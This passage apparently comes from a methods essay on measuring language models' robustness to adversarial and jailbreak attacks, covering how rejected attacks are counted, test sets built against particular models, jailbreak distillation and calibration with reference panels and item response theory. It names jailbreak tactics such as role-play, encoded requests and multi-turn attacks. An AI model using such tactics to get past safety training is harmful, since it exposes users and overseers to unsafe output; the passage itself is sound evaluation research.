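| Llama2-7B | No | 71.73% | 50.82% | 71% |
| Llama2-13B | No | 82.31% | 63.20% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 59.15% | 48.34% | 82% |
| Llama2-7B | Yes | 72.63% | 40.08% | 55% |
| Llama2-13B | Yes | 83.17% | 61.80% | 74% |

Without the worked examples, the filter removed the same share of successful attacks for GPT-3.5 and Llama2-7B, and GPT-3.5 remained the more robust of the two. With the examples, the filter removed nearly half of the successful attacks for Llama2-7B and less than a fifth for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 looked more robust than Llama2-7B before filtering but less robust afterwards.

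The examples hardly changed either model's unfiltered ASR. GPT-3.5's filtered ASR rose because more of its successful attacks passed the filter, and Llama2-7B's fell because fewer did.

Xu and colleagues attribute Llama2-7B's losses to sentence pairs joined by an arrow, which it wrote when it copied the format of the examples. In one film review, an arrow joined "too much of the humor falls flat" to "too much of the humor resonates deeply", and a random handle followed. The filter was right to reject such attacks, since "positive" is a defensible label for a text that contradicts itself.

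Filtering reversed the models' order on only two tasks, film reviews and RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, Llama2-7B's ASR fell from 99.86% to 48.39% and GPT-3.5's from 94.05% to 75.23%. On the two versions of MNLI, a task similar to RTE, Llama2-7B remained the less robust model. On the other two tasks, GPT-3.5 was already slightly less robust before filtering, and the filter widened the gap.

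We can't calculate from these results what the success rate would have been if rejected attacks had been dropped. The share of successes kept differs from the acceptance rate because it leaves out rejected attacks that would have failed anyway. PromptAttack also generates nine variants of each sentence, one per editing instruction, and counts a success if any acceptable variant fools the target. Xu and colleagues don't report how many variants passed the filter.

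They did, however, test the two models on each other's attacks:

| Attacks written by | GPT-3.5 as target | Llama2-7B as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with worked examples | 48.34% | 64.91% |
| Llama2-7B, without worked examples | 38.15% | 50.82% |

GPT-3.5 was more robust against both sets of attacks, by 17 and 13 percentage points. Under its own attacks, it did better on all six tasks, although by less than a point on spotting duplicate questions. Under Llama2-7B's attacks, it did better on five tasks and worse on duplicate questions (33.41% versus 23.77%).

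The attacker's acceptance rate can't explain these differences, because both targets faced the same accepted variants and a restored sentence counted as a failed attack for both. Xu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 is more robust than Llama2. The results under common attacks support that conclusion better than the filtered self-attack scores do.

This evidence has limits. The reversal came from attacks that Llama2-7B wrote with the worked examples, and Xu and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 on those attacks. They also chose the successful variant separately for each target. A target's score is therefore the share of sentences on which at least one of the nine variants worked, and two targets with the same score may have failed on different variants. This treats both targets equally, but it doesn't give them the same fixed prompt for each sentence.

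The scores also depend heavily on how Xu and colleagues worded the classification task. They averaged over four sets of instructions to the target, two of which included worked examples of the classification task. On QNLI, where the target judges whether a sentence answers a question, Llama2-7B's filtered ASR was 5% and 6% without the examples and 78% and 72% with them. GPT-3.5's stayed between 44% and 52% across all four sets.

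This pattern holds more widely. Averaged over five of the six tasks, instructions without examples gave an ASR of 27% for Llama2-7B and 50% for GPT-3.5, while instructions with examples gave 48% for both. (These averages omit one version of MNLI, where the published breakdown for GPT-3.5 matches its unfiltered score.) GPT-3.5 therefore looks clearly less robust than Llama2-7B only when the instructions have no worked examples.

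Newer models have replaced all three, and a current model would be much less likely to copy an arrow from its instructions. The case still illustrates the counting problem, which can arise whenever models differ in how often their attacks pass a filter, as they did in *AutoRed*.

### Ranking attackers and ranking targets

Whether it is fair to replace rejected prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. When ranking attackers, it makes sense to count an invalid prompt as a failed attack, because writing valid prompts is part of the attacker's job. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B as attackers. Each model rewrote 400 false claims so that a fact-checking model would no longer label them as refuted by the evidence. The attackers wrote one version of each claim for each of five tactics, without seeing the fact-checking model's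 responses.

A program then checked whether the original false claim could still be recovered from the rewrite. If it couldn't, Cen and colleagues counted the attack as a failure but kept it in the denominator. One tactic made the claims more complex by adding propositions or ambiguity. With this tactic, Mistral-7B fooled a BERT-based target on 90.0% of claims, while GPT-4.1 fooled the same target on 57.1%. When only valid attacks counted as successes, Mistral-7B's rate fell to 15.1% and GPT-4.1's to 51.7%, which made GPT-4.1 the better attacker.

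Replacement is less of a problem for ranking targets when they all face the same prompts. If the acceptance rate is 40% for every target, and accepted prompts succeed 50% of the time against one target and 70% against another, replacement gives ASRs of 20% and 28%. Dropping gives 50% and 70%, which is the same order with a wider gap. The acceptance rates may differ slightly if the evaluator excludes base prompts that a target already got wrong, since the targets then face slightly different subsets. The choice between the two rules is therefore a problem mainly for attack sets that differ between targets, such as self-generated ones.

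Whether the evaluator rejects invalid prompts at all can still change the order of targets, even on a shared set. Cen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1's colloquial rewrites on the BERT-based model and on one built on Gemma-7B:

| Target | Claims tested | Successes before the check | Valid successes | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 375 | 64 | 9 | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| BERT | 331 | 42 | 34 | 12.7% | 10.3% |

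The Gemma-based model looked less robust before the check and much more robust after it. According to the automatic diagnosis, 45 of its 55 invalid successes had drifted towards what the evidence supported. In an example from another tactic, GPT-4.1 turned the false claim that *Danger UXB* is a desk into the true statement that it is a television series, so a target would be right to stop calling the claim refuted.

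The automatic check makes mistakes too, and their effect depends on the counting rule. Annotators judged 180 of 400 rewrites valid. The check had accepted 210, including 40 invalid ones, and rejected 10 valid ones. A wrongly rejected attack that worked counts as a failure under replacement, while dropping removes it from both the numerator and the denominator. If the check is unusually strict with one attacker's style, replacement will therefore lower that attacker's score directly, while dropping will change it only if the rejected prompts had a different success rate from the accepted ones.

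### How rejection changes the set of base prompts

That last condition often fails, because some base prompts are easier to rewrite acceptably than others. Dropping rejected prompts leaves each attacker with the base prompts that were easy for it to rewrite acceptably. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that an ASR is a poor measurement when the base prompts don't represent the population the evaluator wants to study, and dropping can make even a well-chosen collection unrepresentative.

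Suppose half of 1,000 base sentences are short and half are long. Models A and B are equally robust, each failing on 60% of acceptable attacks on short sentences and 20% of those on long ones. Each model attacks itself, and the filter limits the share of words an attack may change. A adjusts the size of its edits to the length of the sentence and gets 90% of its attacks accepted for both kinds. B usually changes two words, so it gets 90% accepted for long sentences but only 10% for short ones.

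| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted attacks on short sentences | 450 | 50 |
| Accepted attacks on long sentences | 450 | 450 |
| Successes | 360 | 120 |
| ASR with dropping | 40% | 24% |
| ASR with replacement | 36% | 12% |
| ASR on the common subset | 24% | 24% |
| ASR with short and long sentences weighted equally | 40% | 40% |

Dropping rejected prompts makes B look considerably more robust because most of its remaining attacks are on long sentences, which are harder to attack in this example. Replacing them widens the gap. If short sentences had been harder to attack, dropping would have made B look less robust, so the evaluator can't assume that this bias always favours poor writers.

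The common subset removes the bias by comparing A and B on the same sentences. If acceptance of A's and B's attacks is independent within each type of sentence, the subset contains about 405 long sentences and 45 short ones, and both models score 24%. The comparison is fair, but the result mostly reflects long sentences. Weighting is often better. The evaluator computes the success rate for each type of base prompt and combines the rates in their original proportions. Both models then score 40%, although B's rate for short sentences would be imprecise because it would come from only 50 attacks.

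The common subset also shrinks quickly as the number of attackers grows. With eight attackers that each have an acceptance rate of 80%, it would contain only 17% of the base prompts if acceptances were independent. In practice, several attackers tend to have prompts rejected for the same base prompts, so the subset would probably be larger. More seriously, every score depends on which attackers are in the comparison. Adding one attacker with a low acceptance rate can remove hundreds of base prompts and change the ASR of unrelated models.

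Using the same base prompts doesn't make the attacks on them equally strong. If the filter removed B's more aggressive rewrites and kept its milder ones, B would still look too robust on the common subset.

Selection can also distort a comparison of a model's accuracy before and after the attack. Pei and colleagues include only accepted sentences in SelfPrompt's adversarial set, and their definition allows that set to be smaller than the set of facts they started from. If they measured accuracy before the attack on all the base sentences, the two accuracies come from different samples. In 3 of the 48 results they report for the Gemma2 and Phi-3 models, accuracy was higher under attack than before. The largest rise was from 52.7% to 55.0%, for Phi-3-mini. Chance could explain a difference of that size with 1,000 sentences, but so could a filter that kept the easier facts.

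The distortion would carry over into SelfPrompt's robustness score:

robustness = sin(π/2 × accuracy under attack × (1 − (accuracy before attack)^1.7 ÷ 1.7))

If a model's accuracy is 60% before the attack, raising its accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% raises its score from 0.61 to 0.65. The two Gemma2 models' scores differ by only 0.011 in one set-up, so a modest selection effect could outweigh that difference. Measuring the original accuracy only on the base sentences whose rewrites passed would make the two accuracies comparable.

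Dropping does little harm when there is little to drop. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on five paraphrases of each benchmark question and excluded only a few cases. An evaluator can put a limit on the possible harm by imagining that acceptable attacks had existed for all the missing base prompts, and that either all or none of them had worked:

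lowest possible ASR = *a* × *s*

highest possible ASR = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*)

For the first pair of models, with acceptance rates of 90% and 40%, the range is 45% to 55% for A and 28% to 88% for B. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell which model is more robust without assumptions about the missing attacks. If both acceptance rates were 98%, with the same success rates, the ranges would be 49% to 51% for A and about 69% to 71% for B, and the order would be clear. The lower limit is also the ASR under replacement, so replacement treats the target as robust to every attack that the attacker failed to write.

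### Extra drafts hidden by regeneration

Regeneration fills the gaps by giving the attacker more chances to write an acceptable prompt. If every draft has the same chance *a* of passing and the attacker may write up to *k* drafts per base prompt, then:

share of base prompts with an acceptable attack = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

The evaluator still needs a rule for base prompts on which every draft fails. If those count as failed attacks, the first pair of models gets these ASRs:

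| Maximum drafts per base prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 28% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 54.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 69.6% |

B looks more robust than A with up to two drafts, but less robust with three. As the limit rises, the ASR moves from its value under replacement towards its value under dropping, so an evaluator who reports regeneration without the limit omits the number that determines the ranking.

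The calculation assumes that every base prompt is equally easy to rewrite. Suppose instead that B always writes an acceptable attack for 40% of the base prompts and never does for the rest. Its ASR would then stay at 28% however many drafts it wrote. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases.

It also assumes that later drafts are as strong as the ones that pass the first time, which is doubtful. Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites that had fooled a target but failed the validity check, and had GPT-4.1 correct them with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the check, but only 9 still fooled the original target. Most of the attacks had worked because of the errors that GPT-4.1 removed. GPT-4.1 also wrote the final versions of all the prompts, including some that another model had started, so this kind of repair can make it unclear which attacker the evaluator is measuring.

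In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a model scores each rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the attacker can revise the rewrite for a limited number of rounds. A higher similarity threshold makes success harder, partly because the attacker may run out of rounds. The ASR therefore depends on both the threshold and the round limit, so a comparison of two attackers must use the same values for both.

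Some evaluators fix the number of accepted prompts instead of the number of drafts. SelfPrompt, for example, uses 1,000 sentences for each model, knowledge graph and set-up. If the attacker moves on to a new base prompt after each rejection, this is the same as dropping rejected prompts from a larger starting collection, with the same selection bias. If the attacker retries the same base prompt and sees the target's answers between drafts, the weaker writer also gets more attempts against the target.

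An evaluator with a shared attack set could also replace rejected prompts with valid ones made with a different attack technique. The set would keep its size, and the comparison between targets would stay fair because they would all still face the same prompts. But the mix of attacks would change. If a stronger technique replaced one that often produced invalid prompts, the overall ASR would rise even though the targets were no less robust. An evaluator comparing attack techniques should therefore compute each technique's rate from its own prompts and leave the substitutes out.

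## Giving every target the same attacks, or calibrating different ones

Rejected prompts cause problems mostly when each target gets a different attack set. With a shared set, the attacker's clumsy prompts, refusals and low acceptance rate affect every target's attack success rate (ASR) alike.

Even when every target gets the same prompts, the result can depend on which prompts are in the set, because a prompt may work better on one target than another. Suppose role-play prompts succeed against target P 40% of the time and against target Q 20% of the time. Encoded prompts, which hide the request in a cipher, never work on P because it can't decode them, but they work on Q 30% of the time. In a set with equal numbers of each, P's ASR is 20% and Q's is 25%. If role-play prompts make up four fifths of the set, the ranking reverses, with an ASR of 32% for P and 22% for Q.

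This may have affected the MLCommons benchmark, in which Maple and colleagues gave eight systems the same attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and several other kinds of attack produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding tricks may have worked less often because some systems couldn't decode the requests. A more capable system can decode them, and it will comply unless its safety training covers encoded requests.

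### Tests built against one model

A shared set can also be unfair if someone used one of the targets to build it. Suppose two equally robust models, M and N, each fail on 300 of 1,000 prompts, and 150 of the prompts fool both. An evaluator who wants a harder test keeps only the 300 prompts that fool M. On this set, M's ASR is 100% and N's is 50%.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters, using four datasets and 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA test common sense with multiple-choice questions.

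Their method, AFLite, makes a test harder by removing its easy questions. A partly trained "adversary" model first turns each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those numbers as input. It removes any question that enough of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process until few easy questions remain. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with each of the 18 models as the adversary, then tested fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

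Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking changed from one adversary to another, most of all on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

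Phang and colleagues suggest that this instability may arise because adversarial filtering produces tests that are unreliable for comparing models, or because the remaining questions are so hard that the models are close to guessing, which makes the ranks noisy. On the hardest MNLI and SNLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so models adjacent in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 questions remained, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about two points, which is enough to reorder much of the ranking. Noise therefore explains a good deal of the instability.

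When Phang and colleagues tested a model on the set filtered with that same model, its rank usually fell by several places and never rose. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because it would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up.

They found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, which the writers were trying to fool in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance. This evidence is weaker because the hand-written datasets they examined were designed to fool only two of the 18 models.

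The filtering also tended to select questions with disputed answers. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and their agreement was lower on the sets filtered with stronger adversaries. Some of those questions may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled. Combining several adversaries might reduce the penalty for any one of them and make the ranking more stable. However, Phang and colleagues note that it would not solve the problem of disputed answers, which arose with every adversary.

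These were small models, and AFLite selects existing questions instead of rewriting them. The selection effect should still apply to any attack set that keeps prompts because they fooled a particular model, such as AdvGLUE, whose prompts had to fool three older classifiers.

### Choosing prompts with several models

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a shared jailbreak set with four "development models" that they kept out of the final comparison. The four were Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Gemma2-9B and OLMo2-7B. Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran four existing attack methods on each request against each development model. This gave them a large pool of candidate prompts. They tried every candidate on all four development models and selected 500 prompts by one of four rules:

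- Random selection ignores the development models' responses.
- RankBySuccess takes the prompts that jailbreak the most development models.
- BestPerGoal goes through the harmful requests in turn and picks an effective prompt for each, so that no request is left out.
- CombinedSelection picks the best prompt for each request, then fills the remaining places with the most successful prompts overall.

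Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting sets on ten other models, which form 45 pairs. They counted a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' ASRs didn't overlap.

| Selection rule | Average ASR | Pairs separated | Harmful requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
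| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

RankBySuccess produced the strongest attacks but separated the fewest pairs. When most prompts work on most models, the ASRs cluster near the top, much as Phang and colleagues' scores clustered near chance. Random selection was slightly better for ranking targets than any of the three non-random rules. In a multi-turn version, however, CombinedSelection had the highest average ASR and also separated the most pairs (36, against 31 for random selection). An evaluator should therefore check separation directly and not assume that weaker prompts give a clearer ranking.

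The prompts worked well on models that had no part in their selection. In a larger test with 13 such models, ten had a higher ASR than the development models' average. Zhang and colleagues write that all 13 exceeded 60%, including OpenAI's o1. In their test for family bias, however, one held-out model, Llama3-8B-RR, had an ASR of only 7%.

In that test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the set was unfair to relatives of the development models. They removed both Llama models from the development group, rebuilt the set and retested two other Llama models, then did the same with Gemma. The four ASRs fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and only one model changed rank, by one place. With 500 prompts, chance could produce changes of that size.

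The whole ranking was also fairly stable. Removing one family of development models reversed the order of two or three of the 45 pairs. Building a new set with none of the original prompts reversed four, so removing a family changed the ranking no more than replacing the prompts did.

These results are compatible with the large penalty found by Phang and colleagues, who tested the adversary itself. Zhang and colleagues used four models for selection instead of one, and tested other models from the same families. Together, the studies suggest that it is essential to exclude the exact models used in construction, but less important to exclude their whole families.

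### When a tested model helped to build the test

Maple and colleagues had a rule for this in the MLCommons benchmark, but it failed to exclude one model. Many jailbreak techniques have several settings. To choose among them, they applied each technique to about 15 development prompts, which they didn't reuse in the benchmark, and tried the results on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the settings with the highest ASRs across the three models.

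Maple and colleagues' rule excludes any model that helps to create attacks or choose settings. However, one technique used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and the benchmark also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, the same model in a compressed format. They noticed the overlap after collecting the responses and kept both the technique and the model. They acknowledge that Qwen may look less resistant than it is.

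They also worked out a limit on the bias. The benchmark analysed eleven techniques, each with about the same number of responses. Let *R* be Qwen's overall share of unsafe responses under attack and *r* its share on the affected technique. Then:

share without the affected technique = (11*R* − *r*) ÷ 10

reduction = (*r* − *R*) ÷ 10, which is at most (1 − *R*) ÷ 10

If *R* is 0.30, removing the technique could lower Qwen's unsafe-response rate by at most 0.07, or 7 percentage points. (Maple and colleagues give the limit as "(1-R)/10 percentage points", which would be a hundred times too small with *R* as a proportion.) They say the change wouldn't alter Qwen's grade, but 7 points is a lot in a benchmark where attacks raised the average unsafe-response rate by only 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The change would reach 7 points only if every response to the affected technique was unsafe,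 so it is probably much smaller. Recomputing the scores without that technique would show how large it is.

The limit covers only the technique that used Qwen to write prompts. Qwen also helped choose the settings for the other techniques, which may have biased them all slightly against Qwen, and removing one technique doesn't correct that.

For version 1.1, Maple and colleagues plan to check every candidate before testing begins against a recorded list of the models used to generate attacks or judge responses. They will match the underlying model files rather than the names that hosting services use, which should catch cases like "Turbo". The list should also include the models that help choose settings.

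The rule will not exclude models related to those used to help choose the settings. Version 1.0 tested newer Gemma and DeepSeek models whose predecessors had been used in this way. Two of the newer models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, so they show no obvious sign of being penalized for the connection.

### Calibrating attack sets that differ

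Evaluators can't always use the same attacks on every target. A developer may have withdrawn an old model before the new attacks existed, or two organisations may keep their prompts secret. The MLCommons benchmark also changed its attacks between releases. In version 0.5, attacks lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as progress in safety, because the tested systems, base prompts and judges had changed too.

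An evaluator can still try to adjust for attack strength by running each attack set on a reference panel, a fixed group of models outside the ranking. Suppose set A succeeds in 60% of trials against the panel and 45% against target X, while set B succeeds in 40% against the same panel and 35% against target Y. Y has the lower ASR, but it faced weaker attacks.

The adjustment uses log-odds, also called logits:

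adjusted vulnerability = ln(target's ASR ÷ (1 − target's ASR)) − ln(panel's ASR ÷ (1 − panel's ASR))

| | Target X, set A | Target Y, set B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's ASR | 45% | 35% |
| Panel's ASR | 60% | 40% |
| Target's log-odds | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Panel's log-odds | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Adjusted vulnerability | −0.61 | −0.21 |

Both targets are more robust than the panel, X by a wider margin. If both had faced a set of attacks that succeeded against the panel half the time, X's predicted ASR would be 35% and Y's would be 45%. The adjustment makes X look more robust than Y, reversing their unadjusted ranking.

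The gap between the adjusted scores is 0.39. It is less certain than the raw ASRs because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 200 prompts in each set and eight panel models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.82 if all the trials are independent, so it isn't quite established which score is higher. With 500 prompts in each set, the interval is about 0.12 to 0.66.

A panel of one model would take little compute, but any peculiarity of that model would affect every comparison. The MLCommons grades have this weakness because they depend mainly on the ratio of each system's unsafe-response rate to that of a single reference system. The panel should include some models about as robust as the targets, because a panel that fails on every prompt can't show which set of attacks is stronger. Panel models should have no part in writing or selecting the attacks.

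If the panel models differ greatly, the evaluator should average their log-odds instead of pooling their trials. If an attack set succeeds 90% of the time against one model and 30% against another, the pooled ASR is 60%, which has log-odds of 0.41, but the average of the two models' log-odds is 0.67.

### Testing the additivity assumption

This calibration assumes that attack strength and vulnerability are additive:

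log-odds of success = strength of the attack set + vulnerability of the target

Under this assumption, if set A's log-odds against the panel are 0.81 higher than set B's, they must also be 0.81 higher against X and Y. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes a statistical model of this form, fitted to 20,812 attack-response pairs. It has separate terms for the target and for the template behind the attacker's instructions, but none for combinations of the two. Fitting such a model doesn't test the assumption, because the model can't represent a target that is unusually weak against one template.

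Results from *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) allow a rough test. Eight attacker models tried to draw unfaithful answers from two versions of Llama-3.1, and the published confidence intervals imply about 1,500 attempts per pair. If attacker strength and target vulnerability were additive, the last column would be the same in every row, apart from noise.

| Attacker | ASR against Llama 8B | ASR against Llama 70B | Difference in log-odds (70B minus 8B) |
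|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.47% | 1.67% | −0.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.53% | 2.20% | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.20% | 2.93% | −0.37 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.93% | 4.33% | −0.14 |
| Command R | 5.60% | 5.40% | −0.04 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% | −0.12 |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.67% | 7.33% | +0.10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% | +0.27 |

The larger Llama looks more robust under six attackers and less robust under Qwen2-72B and Phi-3.5-mini. A standard test of whether all eight differences are equal gives a p-value of about 0.06, so chance could explain the spread, but the result is borderline. The differences also tend to rise with the attacker's strength. We would expect this if the two targets' curves had different slopes, as they can in the capability-gap analysis. The difference changes by 0.67 from the weakest attacker to the strongest. That is more than the 0.39 between X and Y, so a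 real interaction of this size could put those two targets in the wrong order.

An evaluator can test additivity within the panel by treating each panel model in turn as the target. The evaluator uses the other models to estimate how much stronger set A is than set B, predicts the omitted model's ASR on set B from its ASR on set A, and compares the prediction with the measured ASR. The uncertainty of the final comparison should include the typical prediction error. More prompts won't remove this error, since it comes from real differences in how the models respond.

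Testing X on some prompts from set B and Y on some from set A is even better. If additivity holds, the ASRs should be about 27% for X and 55% for Y. But if both targets are available for the full sets, the evaluator should test both on both sets and skip the calibration.

### Calibrating each prompt with item response theory

Item response theory does the same for individual prompts. It comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) reports a field study in which some students sat AI-written exams and others sat exams made up of standardised test questions. The researchers used answers to a pre-test as "anchors" to put both groups on one scale. In a robustness test, an evaluator could include the same 50 prompts in every attack set as anchors.

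A common version of the theory gives each prompt two numbers:

probability that the target resists = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the target's robustness and *b* is the prompt's difficulty, which is the robustness a target needs to resist it half the time. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the prompt separates robust targets from vulnerable ones. For example, if a prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a target with robustness 0.5 resists it 38% of the time and a target with robustness 1.5 resists it 62% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the figures are 27% and 73%. When every prompt has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, which is the additive assumption applied to each prompt.

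If every target answers every prompt equally often, the Rasch model ranks the targets as their raw scores do. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a security test, every AI agent attempted all 250 tasks four times, so the Rasch model kept the raw-score ranking and added only a common scale for tasks and agents. The model can change the ranking when targets face different prompts, which is the case that matters here.

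*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-number version of item response theory to responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different subsets of a benchmark's prompts. On several benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its score on the full benchmark.

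Their results are less encouraging for simple calibration. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Estimating discrimination takes many models, however. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts, those prompts kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Statistical restraints on extreme values raised this to 76%. A panel of eight or ten models would be far too small to estimate each prompt's discrimination with any confidence.

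Item response theory can also exaggerate differences among the most robust models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 prompts on which 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Robustness estimates for those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and the paper presents the method's ability to separate models with nearly equal scores as an advantage. The difference between safe-response rates of 95.7% and 99.9% is real, since the first means 43 failures in 1,000 and the second means one. But one more failure by the best model would double its failure rate, so its exact position at the top of the scale means little.

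When prompts differ in discrimination, two targets with the same ASR can also get different robustness estimates, because failures on some prompts count more than failures on others. *Position* (2025) warns that this changes what the score means and that readers may misinterpret it. Evaluators who report these estimates should also give the raw ASRs.

All of these methods place each target on a single scale, but safety tests often measure several things at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' responses to HarmBench. They hid some responses, predicted them and scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. A two-number, single-scale model had a log-loss of 0.470, and the best single-scale model they tried had 0.322. Using separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests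 for copyrighted text reduced it to 0.258. A target can therefore be robust to one kind of request and vulnerable to another, and its place on a single scale depends on the mix of requests in the test.

Stewart and colleagues also used differential item functioning, which compares groups of models with the same overall robustness and looks for prompts on which one group still does better. They found several such prompts when they compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of these differences disappeared once they matched the models separately on each kind of request. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether one attacker's prompts are unusually hard for models from that attacker's own family.

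Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, come closest to calibrating attacks with a reference panel. They combined 875 harmful requests with 397 jailbreak techniques and ran each resulting prompt 40 times on each of nine open models. They kept the 293 prompts that at least one panel model resisted between 20% and 80% of the time, and used the Rasch model to estimate their difficulty. Researchers can then place a new model on the existing scale by testing it on some of these prompts.

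The scale was stable within the panel. Wang and colleagues removed each model in turn, recalculated the prompts' difficulties and used them to re-estimate the omitted model's robustness. No estimate of a model's robustness to harmful requests changed by more than 0.034 logits. The prompts' order of difficulty hardly changed either, although the typical prompt's difficulty moved by about 0.1.

Placing new models on the robustness scale was harder. The panel's robustness ran from −0.76 to 1.05, and three of the five new models were above that range. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 4.91 on a short adaptive test and 3.60 on all 293 prompts. After Wang and colleagues added prompts chosen to challenge it, the full-set estimate fell to 3.28. Falcon was more robust than the panel by all three estimates, but the size of its lead depended on the prompts used.

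The Rasch model also fitted some targets badly. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that each panel model would resist about half the time, then calibrated those prompts on the whole panel. The Rasch model predicted resistance close to 50% for most models, but 71% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 83% for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The search had apparently found prompts that were much harder for these two models than their general robustness would suggest.

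None of these groups calibrated attack sets written by competing attacker models. Using item response theory for this is a reasonable extension of their work, but an evaluator would have to retest its assumptions for each group of attackers.

### Fixed sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a target resists prompts prepared in advance. An adaptive attacker reads the target's responses and revises its prompts, as a determined human would, so it gives a better idea of the worst case. A target that does well against a fixed set can still do badly against an adaptive attacker.

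*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses both approaches. Forty people tried to break OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings that varied how much computation it used for reasoning. They had to find 20 successful prompts at each setting. The researchers recorded how many attempts this took, then tried the prompts from each setting at the others. The model was hardest to break directly at the highest setting, but the top three settings resisted the transferred prompts about equally well. A ranking based only on the transferred prompts would have missed the highest setting's advantage.

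Fixed sets also become less useful over time, because developers can train their models on published prompts. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret partly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues instead designed their method so that an evaluator can rerun it with new attacks and new development models. The evaluator will need to calibrate the new set to make its results comparable with the old ones.

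Adaptive attacks are harder to calibrate because each target gets prompts suited to its own weaknesses. Suppose an attacker develops one set of prompts against X and another against Y, and each set works 50% of the time on its intended target. Against the panel, X's prompts work 30% of the time and Y's work 45% of the time. The adjustment gives X a vulnerability of 0.85 and Y one of 0.20, so X looks much less robust even though the attacker was equally successful against both. X's prompts may exploit a weakness that few other models share, and a real attacker wouldn't care whether they also worked on other models.

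For adaptive attacks, the evaluator should keep the procedure the same instead of the prompts, giving each target the same attacker model, instructions and limit on attempts. If the attacker has to change, the evaluator can run both the old and the new one against every panel model, letting them adapt each time, and compare their success rates. Franco could have done this to separate the effect of the newer Qwen attacker from the difference between the two Fable models. This takes much more compute than replaying finished prompts, and it still assumes additivity, which may not hold because the new attacker may have learned a tactic that works on only some targets.

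Replaying the finished prompts on the other targets still helps diagnose why they worked on X. If they work on most models, X probably shares a common weakness. If they work only on X, the attacker has found an attack specific to X that a fixed set would be unlikely to contain.

Evaluators can run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the results separately, since a single average would depend on how many of each they ran. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports results on two benchmarks of published attacks separately from those of a red-teaming exercise. The most advanced attack in that exercise was a conversation of up to 20 turns, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker and a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model as the judge.

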